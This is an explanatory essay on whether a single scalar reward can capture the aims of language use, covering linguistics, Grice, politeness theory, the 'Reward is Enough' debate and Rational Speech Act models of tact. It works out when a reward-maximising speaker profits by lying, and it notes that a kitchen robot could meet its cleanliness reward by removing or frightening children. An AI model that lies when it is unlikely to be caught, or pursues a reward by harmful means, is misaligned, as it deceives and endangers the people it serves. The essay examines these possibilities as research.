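# Whether a single reward can capture the several aims of language use

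## The aims of language and the question of one reward

People use language to inform one another, persuade, keep trust, spare feelings and show what they feel, and a single sentence sometimes has to serve two aims that conflict. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on what it does, disagree about whether one can describe a human speaker, or build an artificial one, as an agent that tries to maximize a single number. Some think so because they regard the other aims as means to whatever the number measures. Some grant that the aims are distinct and hold that a speaker weighs them on one scale. Others would keep the aims apart, as a list of separate numbers or as limits that the speaker may not cross.

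The aims of language use can conflict immediately or over time. An immediate conflict arises when a friend asks her guest how her cake tasted, and it was bad. If he says it was dreadful, she learns something useful but feels hurt. If he says it was delicious, she is happy but may serve the same cake at a wedding. A conflict over time arises when a man wants a colleague to back his plan today and trust him tomorrow. Overstating the plan's chances would probably win her support, but he could lose her trust if she later learns that the plan did worse than he said.

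### What people do with language

Linguists were classifying the uses of language long before anyone tried to attach a reward to them. The German psychologist Karl Bühler took from Plato the idea that a word is a tool one person uses to tell another something about things. In a 1934 book he distinguished three functions, one for each part of that relation: representation of the things, expression of the speaker's state, and appeal to the hearer, whom the speaker wants to influence. The linguist Roman Jakobson later expanded the list to six. He renamed Bühler's three functions referential, emotive and conative, and added the phatic, metalingual and poetic functions. Phatic talk, such as "Hello?" or a remark to a stranger about the weather, opens a channel between people and keeps it open. Metalingual talk is about the language itself. In the poetic function, the speaker attends to the wording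 for its own sake.

Michael Halliday, the founder of systemic functional linguistics, returned to three functions but divided them differently. In his account, grammar has an ideational function, which is to help people make sense of experience, an interpersonal function, which is to help them deal with one another, and a textual function, which is to connect sentences into a text. Halliday found all three in every clause. In the linguist Ruqaiya Hasan's reading, Bühler thought that his functions worked one at a time and that representation was the most important. The inventories therefore differ on how many functions there are and on whether one remark can have several at once.

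Researchers in communication studies classify what people want when they talk, which is closer to what is at stake in the cake case. Caughlin and Wilson's *Multiple goals theories* describes three broad kinds of goal. Instrumental goals define the task (getting the colleague's support, telling the friend whether to use the recipe again). Interpersonal goals, which other writers call relational, concern the relationship. Identity goals concern the impression that a speaker wants to give of himself and of the other person. The guest wants to seem honest, and he wants his friend to still look like a competent cook. Caughlin and Wilson add that people usually have more than one such goal at a time and that the goals often compete.

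Two studies of conflict provide some direct evidence for this. *Dynamic Goals* (Keck, 2005) applied Clark and Delia's (1979) division into instrumental, relational and identity goals to 47 conflict conversations between close friends or dating partners, and found that different goals went with different tactics. The more the task and their own image mattered to people, the more they used distributive tactics, in which each side presses its own case against the other's. *Goal Variability in Serial Argumentation* (Worley, 2013) followed goals through time. Seventy-five couples spent ten minutes on camera discussing a real, continuing argument. Each partner then watched the recording alone and reported, minute by minute, how much goals concerning self, partner, relationship and task had mattered. That method fits what the review *Dynamic goal processes* describes as a growing recognition in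 the field that goals can shift during a conversation.

These studies rely on self-reports in categories supplied by the researchers, but they make it hard to believe that speakers attend to only one thing. A rating scale can't show whether the several things they attend to matter separately or all matter for the sake of something further.

### Where the aims collide

Two theories of language use explain in more detail why a speaker runs into conflict. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is normally cooperative, and that each party expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under this Cooperative Principle he set out four groups of more specific maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), and they should try to say what is true, leaving out what they believe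 to be false or lack evidence for (quality). They should also be relevant (relation), and they should be brief and orderly and avoid obscurity and ambiguity (manner).

The maxims can clash even when a speaker only wants to inform. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a mutual friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for their purpose, so it falls short on the maxim of Quantity, but the speaker doesn't know the town, and a more exact answer would have broken the maxim of Quality. The hearer can infer that the speaker doesn't know. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without stating it.

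The guest's problem is different, because he knows exactly how the cake tasted. His obstacle is the rule "Be polite", which Grice put outside his four groups of maxims. Grice regarded it as one of many aesthetic, social and moral maxims that people also follow in conversation, whereas his own maxims, as he had stated them, served the most effective exchange of information. He immediately admitted that this purpose was too narrow and that the scheme would also have to cover influencing other people's actions. The cake case therefore sets one of Grice's maxims against a different kind of rule, and he offered no common measure for the two.

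Grice did describe ways out of such a conflict. The guest can quietly violate the maxim of Quality and say "delicious", in which case he is liable to mislead. He can opt out by making it plain that he would rather not say. Or he can flout a maxim so openly that his friend sees he means something else. Grice's own example is a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance, from which the reader infers that the candidate is no good at philosophy. A guest who warmly praises the icing and says nothing more does much the same. He conveys his verdict without saying anything false, and his friend can pretend not to have noticed. Indirect speech can therefore ease a conflict between aims, but it rarely removes it, because a friend who takes the hint may still be hurt, and she learns nothing if she misses it.

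One passage in Grice bears closely on the later dispute about reward. He noticed that a long-winded speaker earns milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false, which suggests that truthfulness is one consideration among others but carries more weight. He then wondered whether the maxim against saying false things belonged in his list at all, since the other maxims might apply only once a speaker has satisfied it. Truthfulness would then be a precondition for the other maxims rather than something to weigh against them. Grice left the question open and kept the maxim in the list for convenience.

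Brown and Levinson (1987) studied Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English, and proposed in *Politeness* that the same principles underlie polite speech everywhere. Their central notion is face, the self-image that people want others to respect in conversation. Positive face is the desire to be liked and valued, and negative face is the desire to act freely and not be imposed on. Many ordinary things people need to say threaten one or the other. Telling the friend that her cake was bad threatens her positive face. Asking the colleague for her support threatens her negative face, because it pressures her to do something she would not otherwise have done.

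A speaker with something face-threatening to say has several options, which the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) lays out as a branching diagram. He can say it baldly. He can say it with some redress, either by showing that he likes and values the hearer or by softening the imposition. He can go "off the record" and hint, so that nobody can hold him to one meaning. Or he can keep quiet. As the threat grows, a rational speaker moves down this list, giving up some clarity at each step and finally the whole message. For Brown and Levinson, the size of the threat depends on the social distance between speaker and hearer, the power one has over the other, and how serious the act is considered in their culture. The theory begins with several wants and ends with a single degree of threat that guides the choice. That could encourage anyone who hopes to reduce the aims of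 speech to one number, although a scale of threats to face is still some way from one that measures both face and truth.

Other scholars have disputed the claim to universality. Gu and Mao, who worked on Chinese, and Wierzbicka, who worked on Polish, argued that the two kinds of face do not fit the societies they studied. Brown herself, in a later survey (2017, in *Politeness and impoliteness*), described a shift towards treating politeness as something people negotiate within particular interactions and cultures. If the critics are right, a list of the wants a speaker has to respect may not carry over from one society to another, which would make it hard to write the list in advance.

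The theory of face also gives a way to look at persuasion in recorded conversations. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, labelled 296 online dialogues in which one person tried to get another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. Each utterance could raise or attack the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which makes eight possible face acts. Some remarks do two things at once: a person who refuses to give because she distrusts the charity asserts her own freedom and lowers the charity's standing. Such remarks turned out to be rare in the data, though, at about 2% of utterances. People seem to spread their aims over a conversation more than they pack them into one sentence, at least where face is concerned. (The labels did not record whether a remark also informed, so a request that carried facts about the charity would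 count as one act.)

In the 231 conversations that ended in a donation, persuaders spent 23% of their utterances on raising the other person's positive face, against 16% in the 65 that did not. Dutt and colleagues attribute this at least partly to persuaders complimenting people who had already shown themselves willing to give, so the difference doesn't prove that kindness persuades. The participants were also anonymous to each other, so persuaders had little reason to worry about whether the other person would trust them the next day. The corpus therefore covers the persuasion in the case of the man with the plan, but not the need to keep the other person's trust, which makes his case hard.

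### Why a list of functions is not yet a set of objectives

The inventories of language functions don't establish that a speaker has several objectives, though that may be true. Bühler compared language to a tool, and a tool's different uses can serve one goal. A carpenter who uses a hammer to drive nails and pull them out may want only to finish the house. Similarly, a person can inform, flatter and joke only to make a sale. Halliday's functions are even further from objectives, since they are properties of grammar that appear in every clause, whatever the speaker wants. He also thought that the interpersonal side of a clause puts very little constraint on its content. If so, grammar doesn't force anyone to choose between truth and kindness, and the conflict in the cake case comes from the particular situation.

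Goals are better evidence than functions because they belong to speakers. But even competing goals can serve one end. A delivery firm wants its drivers to be quick and to save fuel. These goals conflict on every trip, and the firm cares about both because it wants profit. Grice similarly distinguished the immediate aim that people share in a joint task from the ultimate aims that each of them has. He also hoped to show that his many maxims are reasonable rules for anyone who cares about the central goals of communication, though he was not sure that this could be done. A list of goals can't establish that a speaker has several objectives. One would have to show that no single further end explains how he settles the conflicts between them.

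### Reward, utility and weights

In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is the number an agent receives after an action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation, and the agent learns by changing this rule to increase its total reward. A *scalar reward* is a single number at each step, while a *vector reward* is a list of numbers, one for each objective.

Suppose the guest can choose from three replies, and someone scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it informs the friend and on how well it spares her feelings. The scores are invented.

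| Reply | Informs | Spares feelings | Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Informing weighs more (0.8 and 0.2) | Feelings weigh more (0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was dreadful." | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| "It was a little dry." | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| "It was delicious." | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

With a vector reward, the guest who says "a little dry" receives the pair (6, 7), which is 6 for informing and 7 for feelings. The pairs alone do not determine which reply is best, because the bluntest reply scores highest on informing and the sweetest scores highest on feelings. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results to give one number. With equal weights, "a little dry" gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5, the highest of the three replies. With a weight of 0.8 on informing, "dreadful" scores highest, and with 0.8 on feelings, "delicious" does. The cake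 is the same in each case, so choosing the weights in effect chooses the reply.

A *utility function* is any rule that gives each outcome one number, which lets us rank outcomes and gambles over them. Gambles matter because a speaker seldom knows how a hearer will take a remark. The weighted sum is the simplest such rule for several objectives. Another rule, which needs no weights, gives each reply the lower of its two scores. The replies then score 0, 6 and 0, so "a little dry" again ranks first.

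The reward for the man with the plan has to cover more than one day. Suppose it measures only how much support he gets from his colleague. If he exaggerates, he might get 8 today and 0 tomorrow, when his colleague has stopped listening, while a candid pitch gets 5 each day. Candour gives the higher total, 10 to 8, even though trust isn't scored directly. A designer using a vector reward would score trust as a separate component, so losing it would count even if the man had nothing left to persuade his colleague of.

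Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are often trained with a numerical reward from a *reward model*, a network trained to score their replies. Developers usually train the reward model on human comparisons of one reply with another. A person who marks "a little dry" as better than "dreadful" records which reply she prefers, but not whether she prefers it for being kinder or for being closer to the truth.

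### Three questions in one

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities, including language, serve to maximise a scalar reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that such a reward may be enough for language to arise but not for the full complexity of human speech. They gave the example of an agent that wants to persuade another while keeping the other's long-term trust.

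Their disagreement mixes three questions that could have different answers. One is whether everything the guest might say can be ranked by giving each remark a number, so that the better remark always has the higher one. This question concerns the structure of preferences, and nobody has to learn anything for it to have an answer. The answer would be no if, for example, the guest could not compare some hurts with some falsehoods, even after thinking it over.

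Even if a single scale could rank every remark perfectly, one number might still make a poor training signal. Some person or device has to score each reply, and the agent learns from what that score measures. If the score is based on how pleased a friend looks when the agent comments on their cooking, the agent will learn to say "delicious" whether or not the food is good. An agent that receives 6.5 also cannot tell from the number alone whether it did well by being honest or by being kind. Conversely, a crude number might be good enough to train a decent speaker, even if no single scale captures that speaker's preferences exactly.

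The remaining question is whether a speaker must keep the aims separate internally. Two guests might give the same reply to every friend about every cake, even though one separately estimates what his friend will believe and how she will feel, then balances the two, while the other relies only on a trained sense of what is fitting to say. A single utility function describes both guests' choices equally well, so we can't tell from their replies which guest is which. Knowing what kind of reward they were trained on wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent trained on a single number might learn to estimate belief and feeling separately if that improved its score.

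## One reward, with the other aims as means to it

The simplest account of the several aims of language use is that a speaker maximises one reward, and that the other aims are means to it. A hungry person informs, flatters, bargains and makes friends because doing so helps them get food. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for this view. It was written by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

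### Why a single reward might be enough

Models that learn only to predict text do many things well, but Silver and colleagues doubt that prediction covers everything people do with language. One reason is that a speaker changes what listeners think, and so what they do. An utterance is then an action like any other, and an agent can learn which utterances bring reward. A salesperson learns to tailor her language to maximise sales, and a politician to maximise votes. Researchers have since trained language models on both goals. Another reason is that people face situations that no collection of text covers, as when someone has to find the words to settle a rival's new grievance before the rival attacks.

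Suppose food is an agent's only reward. The agent gets more food if it can follow a description of where food is, explain to others how to grow it, and negotiate for a share. Long-term relationships are useful too, because they help in later negotiations. So informing, persuading and keeping trust all help the agent get food, even though it isn't rewarded for them directly.

Such aims can conflict, but an agent may still learn to balance them from a single crude reward. Silver and colleagues give a good example from the game of Go. Players have to balance territory against influence and attack against defence, and programmers long struggled to combine separate modules for these skills. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, at the end of the game. From this reward it learned to balance the competing aims, and to do so differently from one position to the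 next.

The same could hold for the guest. Suppose his one reward is the number of pleasant evenings he will spend at his friend's table over the coming years. Calling her cake "dreadful" might end the invitations, and calling it "delicious" would bring the same cake back every month. If she is about to bake it for a wedding, honesty becomes more valuable, because she may blame him if it goes badly. In the table of three replies, someone had to choose how much informing and sparing feelings should count. Here that would depend, case by case, on what each remark leads to, which I think is the most attractive feature of the view.

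Sutton applies this view to human goals generally. Researchers who gave a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015 recall him responding that there was no such thing as a multi-objective problem. He explained his reasoning in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson. People say they want money, a big car, a house and good relationships, and they find they can't have them all. Sutton holds that they are really choosing between strategies for getting one ultimate thing, and that the choice feels like a conflict of goals because they can't follow every strategy at once.

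This view differs from Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, though the two are easy to confuse. Sutton's hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. This is true only under certain formal conditions. The hypothesis concerns which goals a number can express, whereas Silver and colleagues make a claim about which abilities emerge when an agent pursues one such goal. Either could be true without the other. A designer who writes a reward of half informing and half sparing feelings has expressed her goal as one number, but she put both aims in by hand, so her agent is no evidence that either would arise as a means. Conversely, a reward for food might be enough to produce fluent and tactful speakers even if some other goals can't be expressed as a scalar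 reward.

### Trust as a means

Trust is a good test because Vamplew and colleagues chose it as their example of an aim that pulls against persuasion. Suppose a speaker tries to persuade the same listener in every round, with invented payoffs of 1 for honest persuasion and 3 for a lie she believes. After each lie, she finds out with probability q. Once she does, she ignores him, and he earns 0 in every later round. A reward one round later counts g times as much as a reward now, where g is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. We can also read g as the chance that the relationship lasts for another round.

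A speaker who is always honest expects 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). A speaker who always lies gets 3 now, and with probability 1 − q he is in the same position a round later. His expected total L therefore satisfies L = 3 + g(1 − q)L, so L = 3/(1 − g + gq). Honesty does better when

1/(1 − g) > 3/(1 − g + gq),

which simplifies to g > 2/(2 + q). Lying only now and then doesn't help the speaker escape this threshold. A liar who gets away with it is back where he started, so if one lie is worth telling, the next one is too.

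| Chance that she finds out about a lie (q) | Honesty pays when g exceeds | Average length of relationship at that g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 201 rounds |

So a single reward with no term for trust can make a speaker trustworthy, and can also make him react to a loss of trust immediately, before he has lost any reward. In the AIhub interview, Sutton describes how a reinforcement learning agent forms a *value function*, a learned prediction of the reward still to come, and how a sudden drop in that prediction is itself bad news. With g = 0.9, an honest speaker's position is worth 10. If he lies and his colleague finds out, he collects 3 but his prospects fall from 10 to 0, which leaves him 7 worse off. He could feel that loss as soon as he sees her face harden, and it would feel to him like caring about her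 trust.

Lying brings the speaker more reward than honesty when the chance that the listener would find out is below the threshold, which is about 22% at g = 0.9. He has even less reason to be honest when the relationship has a known end. Suppose that he doesn't discount the future at all, that she finds out about one lie in ten, and that he knows which round is the last. Working backwards from that round shows that his best policy is to be honest until eleven rounds remain and then lie in all eleven. If she always finds out, he lies only in the last round. In both cases he values her trust for the future reward it will bring him, which is small near the end.

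A defender can answer that in real relationships, people rarely know which conversation will be their last, and a listener who finds out about a lie tells her friends. Both facts mean that honesty benefits the speaker more often. But his honesty still depends on that benefit, and a speaker who can tell which of his claims the listener can check will do best by being careful with those and careless with the rest.

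The view sounds partly right as a description of people, since many of us are more careful with colleagues than with strangers, but it is more worrying as a plan for building a speaker. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that is rewarded only for cleanliness and learns to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could earn the same reward by getting rid of the children. Frightening the children might also keep the kitchen as clean as encouraging them does, in which case the reward would give the robot no reason to prefer the kinder words.

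### Shared and conflicting interests

The claim that communication can arise from reward has some experimental history. Researchers have studied for decades whether artificial agents will invent signals if signalling helps them, and they began using deep neural networks in about 2016. The field is usually called emergent communication. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) counts a system as an instance only if nobody fixes the signalling code in advance, and it excludes models that only learn from human text. Experiments that meet this definition are therefore a fair test, at least on a small scale, of whether a reward can give rise to informing.

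Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a prison riddle. Each day a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch and may flip it, and he may also announce that everyone has now visited the room. A true announcement frees the prisoners and gives the whole group a reward of 1, while a false one gives it a reward of -1. With three prisoners, the agents learned the best possible strategy within 5,000 episodes. After the second day, each visitor could tell from the position of the switch whether one or two prisoners had been there before him. The agents received no reward for informing each other, but learned to do so because it helped them win their release.

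With four prisoners, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Trial and error failed again in a game where two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time, and received a reward only for correct guesses at the end. A useful signal brings the sender no reward until the receiver understands it, so the sender tends to drop the signal before then. Foerster and colleagues got much better results when they passed corrections from the listener's network directly back to the speaker's during training. They compare this to the quick nonverbal feedback that people give each other face to face. The shared reward defined the task well enough, but the agents needed more than the reward to learn it. Sutton could accept this, since he told Hanson that reward is enough for stating the problem and that he wasn't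 claiming it was enough for the solution.

Lazaridou and colleagues studied a simpler game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016). As *ReferentialGym* (2020) describes it, a sender and a receiver look at the same two images. Only the sender knows which one is the target, and the receiver has to guess it from a symbol the sender chooses. An earlier pilot study, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), gave both agents a point whenever the receiver picked the right object. The agents learned codes that worked but did not necessarily divide up meanings the way human languages do.

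In all of these games the agents win or lose together, so none has a reason to exaggerate. They also have no feelings to hurt. The experiments support the idea that informing can be a means to reward, but they do not test tact or trust.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens to communication when the interests of the sender and receiver differ. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and can say anything without penalty. The receiver can't check what he says, and she then acts on what she has heard. Suppose the man's plan has a chance of success between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only he knows what it is. His colleague wants her level of support to equal that chance, while he always wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between her actual level of support and the level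 that person wants.

He can't just tell her the figure, because she knows he would add 0.1 to it if she took him at his word. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the chance is below 0.3 or above it. She then gives 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. A man whose plan has a chance of exactly 0.3 would like her to give 0.4, halfway between the two, so he gains nothing by lying about which side he is on. If their interests were closer, he could draw finer distinctions. Once he wants 0.25 more than she does, nothing he says can inform her.

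Both parties in this model maximise a single number, so the result does not count against the one-reward view. Silver and colleagues expect agents to bluff and hide information when they learn among other agents that have their own rewards. Crawford and Sobel add a measure of how quickly informing stops being a useful means to reward once the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. Their sender speaks only once. A sender who expected to meet the receiver again would have the incentives in the table above, but in both models the sender is honest to the extent that honesty increases its reward.

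### Speech that serves no further end

Some speech doesn't seem to get the speaker anything. People swear when they hit a thumb with nobody around, and some write diaries that they later burn. Hanson made a similar point to Sutton in the interview, saying that people write, sing and dance, and the rewards for it "seem non-existent". Glukhov adds philosophy, religion and literature, which can require great sacrifice from the people who make them.

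Sutton answered that a simple goal can produce enormous complexity, as checkmate does in chess and reproduction does in evolution. That is true, but it doesn't explain what the person with the diary gains. A defender needs a more specific answer, and a few are possible.

One defence of the single reward is that solitary expression is a by-product. Someone who cries out in company usually gets help, and the habit may take too little effort to be worth switching off when he is alone. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, a July 2021 critique, recalls a similar example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. A dome on four arches leaves triangular spaces between the arches, and in St Mark's in Venice these spaces are decorated and look as though someone planned the building around them. Roitblat uses the example against people who find a purpose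 in everything. I think it also helps the defender, because an agent that learned from one reward could easily have habits that the reward never reinforced. Swearing at a hammer fits this pattern well, but years of work on a poem that nobody will read do not, since further learning ought to remove a habit that takes so much effort.

The other reply is that expression is rewarding in itself. Silver and colleagues allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal for which someone, or evolution, selected it. A human child may enjoy babbling and singing because children who enjoyed them grew up to have more descendants. Expression would then be a means to reproduction in evolutionary terms, even though the child sings for enjoyment. Vamplew and colleagues emphasize this distinction. They argue that evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, drink,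 company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal.

The second reply accounts for the diary and the poem. It could also account for trust if people find lying unpleasant even in the last round. But it changes the view, because if singing, honesty and food are each rewarding to a person, none of them is merely a means to another. They all contribute to the person's total reward.

### Could anything count against it?

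Because a defender can easily add such rewards, critics suspect that the hypothesis explains nothing. Roitblat calls it circular. He argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the maximising of reward. He compares this to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

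For language he goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would have said that some feature of the painting had earned that response in the past. Chomsky pointed out that the person could also have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could have explained either remark the same way. Similarly, we can explain the guest's "delicious" by saying he wanted his friend's approval, or his "dreadful" by saying he wanted a reputation for candour. An explanation that would fit anything he said doesn't help us predict what he will say.

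Glukhov anticipates the reply that literature or religion must trace back to some reward, such as social cohesion. If each use of language has its own reward, he argues, then those separate rewards explain the behaviour and the single reward adds nothing. He also thinks that once a reward includes everything that might motivate a person, nobody can say what that person is maximising. I find these points stronger than his example of capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to scare others away from food. He argues that no single reward can reconcile what the caller gains with what the group loses. But the hypothesis concerns one agent's reward, and a monkey that lies for food is one of the easiest cases for it to explain.

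Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They grant that someone can induce any behaviour by picking a suitable reward for it, but they claim that language and the other abilities will arise from rewards that nobody picked with those abilities in mind. In their most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might eventually have to found a company and persuade people to help. This is a substantive claim. If a capable learner in a rich world, rewarded for collecting pebbles, came to speak tactfully and keep its promises, that would be striking support for it.

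A failure would be harder to interpret. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how fast such agents learn, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments, so a defender could always blame the learner or the environment. Perhaps for this reason, some people read the paper as a proposal about how to frame the study of intelligence, to be judged by its usefulness. Lecture slides from McGill University call it a thought experiment. Sutton told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which comes close to conceding Roitblat's point. But he also called the single number his null hypothesis, which implies that evidence could overturn it.

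The view becomes testable for human speech if its defenders name the reward before looking at what people say. If the man with the plan wants only his colleague's support, he should exaggerate more as his retirement approaches, and more about things she can't check. If he stays honest in his last week about something nobody will ever check, her support wasn't all he wanted. A defender could still add a dislike of lying to the man's reward, but would then have to say how much support the man would give up to avoid a lie, which is a question about how to weigh two aims.

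## Several aims weighed in one utility

A man who wants his colleague's support but dislikes lying has to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other. Many cognitive scientists suppose that such a speaker gives each possible remark a single score that combines all his aims, and tends to choose the remark with the highest score. The aims need not serve one another or any further reward, so the view doesn't have to explain what someone gains by writing a diary and burning it. It does have to explain how much each aim contributes to the score.

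Defenders of the view that one utility can combine several aims have expressed it in formulas and tested them against people's word choices. Most of these formulas extend the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 for speakers who only want to inform. In this model, a speaker chooses the words with the best expected effect on a listener, and the listener works out what the speaker means by considering why the speaker chose them.

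### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of these objects but may use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The reasoning starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who takes words at face value. If she hears "blue", she rules out the green square and thinks the two blue objects equally likely. Let s be the state of the world (here, the object the speaker means) and u what he says. Then

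P₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × fit(u, s).

P(s) is how likely she thought s was beforehand. The fit is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means she rescales the results to add up to 1.

The speaker scores each utterance by how much it would tell this listener:

U(u; s) = ln P₀(s | u) − cost(u).

The natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the listener gives to the truth is 0 if the speaker's words would leave her certain of it, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Longer utterances carry a larger penalty. The speaker says u with probability proportional to exp(α × U), where U is the utterance's score, so he picks the highest-scoring utterance more reliably when α is larger. Suppose that α is 1, that all words carry the same penalty, and that he means the blue circle. "Circle" would leave her certain, and "blue" would leave her giving the blue circle a probability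 of one half, so he says "circle" two times out of three and "blue" the rest of the time.

A *pragmatic listener* knows that speakers choose their words in this way, and she reasons backwards from the words to the state:

P₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × (the speaker's probability of saying u in s).

When the listener hears "blue", she reasons that a speaker who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle". A speaker says "blue" half the time when he means the blue square and a third of the time when he means the blue circle, so she gives the square a probability of 60%. This inference is a small implicature of the kind Grice described.

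Scontras and colleagues rearrange the speaker's formula into a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The truth term is either 1 or 0, so a speaker who has something true to say never says something false, however short or striking. This version of the model makes truthfulness a precondition for the other maxims, a possibility Grice had raised.

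### Scoring three replies about a bad cake

In *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) gave the speaker a second aim, kindness. They measured it by how good the listener would think things were if she believed the speaker. They then scored the speaker by a weighted sum of how well he met each aim.

Suppose the friend's cake can be bad, fine or great, that these are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her, and that she thinks them equally likely before the guest speaks. The cake was bad. "Terrible" is true only of a bad cake, while "not amazing" is true of a bad or fine one. The guest puts weight p on informing her and 1 − p on kindness, and we can ignore any penalty for the extra word in "not amazing".

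| Reply | Literal listener's probability that the cake was bad | Logarithm of that | Expected worth | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.19p |

"Not amazing" scores higher when 0.5 is greater than 1.19p, or when p is below about 0.42. A guest who weighs the aims equally (p = 0.5) would slightly prefer "terrible". He says it 52% of the time with α at 1 and 72% of the time with α at 10.

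The figure of 0.42 depends on the unit we use to measure worth. If we changed only the unit, so that a fine cake was worth 2 to her and a great one 4, "not amazing" would win up to a weight of 0.59. The model adds logarithms of probabilities to ratings of cakes, so we can learn little from a weight on kindness alone.

The calculation so far leaves out the most familiar reply, which is to call a bad cake amazing. If "amazing" is true only of a great cake, then a literal listener who hears it gives a bad cake a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No gain in kindness can offset that, so a guest who used words this strictly would praise a bad cake only if he put no weight on informing. Yet people who care about the truth tell white lies every day.

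The usual solution lets words fit a state to some degree. Suppose that after hearing "amazing" the literal listener gives a bad cake a probability of 0.05, a fine one 0.15 and a great one 0.80. The false compliment then scores 1.75 − 4.75p, which beats the other replies when p is below about 0.35. Between 0.35 and 0.42 the guest says "not amazing", and above 0.42 he says "terrible".

With graded meanings, a lie lowers the guest's utility by only a finite amount, so enough kindness can outweigh it. The size of that loss depends heavily on how well the false word is assumed to fit. If "amazing" fitted bad and fine cakes only a thousandth as well as great ones, the guest would use it only when p was below 0.19. It is also a little odd to describe a scrupulous person as someone for whom words have strict meanings. A guest who refuses to lie may know that "amazing" is a loose word, and refuse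 because he thinks lying is wrong.

### What the friend has to work out

The friend knows that guests are sometimes kind, so she can't assume the compliment is true. Suppose that equal numbers of guests are candid (p = 0.8), balanced (p = 0.4) and kind (p = 0.2), and that each always gives the highest-scoring reply. With the graded meaning of "amazing", they would say the following.

| Guest | Bad cake | Fine cake | Great cake |
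|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
| Balanced | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" | "Amazing" |
| Kind | "Amazing" | "Amazing" | "Amazing" |

The guest says "amazing" in six of the nine cells, and the cake was great in only three of those six. So if the friend hears "amazing" and knows nothing about this guest, there is an even chance that her cake was great and a one in six chance that it was bad. If she knew the guest was candid, she could be sure the cake was great, but if she knew he was kind, she would learn nothing about it. "Not amazing" is even harder to interpret, because it means the cake was fine if the guest is candid and bad if he is balanced.

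The guest needs only the total score to choose his reply, regardless of how much came from honesty and how much from kindness. To understand that reply, his friend has to work out what mixture of the two would have led him to give it. So even if a single number determines what a speaker says, an account of how people understand him has to include the separate aims. A wife of thirty years might have learned from experience what her husband's "not amazing" means, but she couldn't rely on that knowledge with a stranger, or on a day when her husband had a reason to be kinder than usual.

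People seem to reason about aims in this way. In one of the 2016 experiments, Yoon and colleagues gave 35 people short stories in which Ann had, for example, baked a cake and asked Bob about it. Each story included Bob's aim, which was to be honest, nice or mean, and his answer, which was one of five words from "terrible" to "amazing". Participants then judged how he really felt on a scale of five hearts. When Bob wanted to be nice, they discounted his praise, especially strong praise, but believed his negative answers.

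Another 45 people instead saw Bob's true opinion and his words, and rated how likely it was that he wanted to be honest, nice or mean. Their honesty ratings were highest when his words matched his opinion, and their niceness ratings rose as his words became more positive. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in these ratings.

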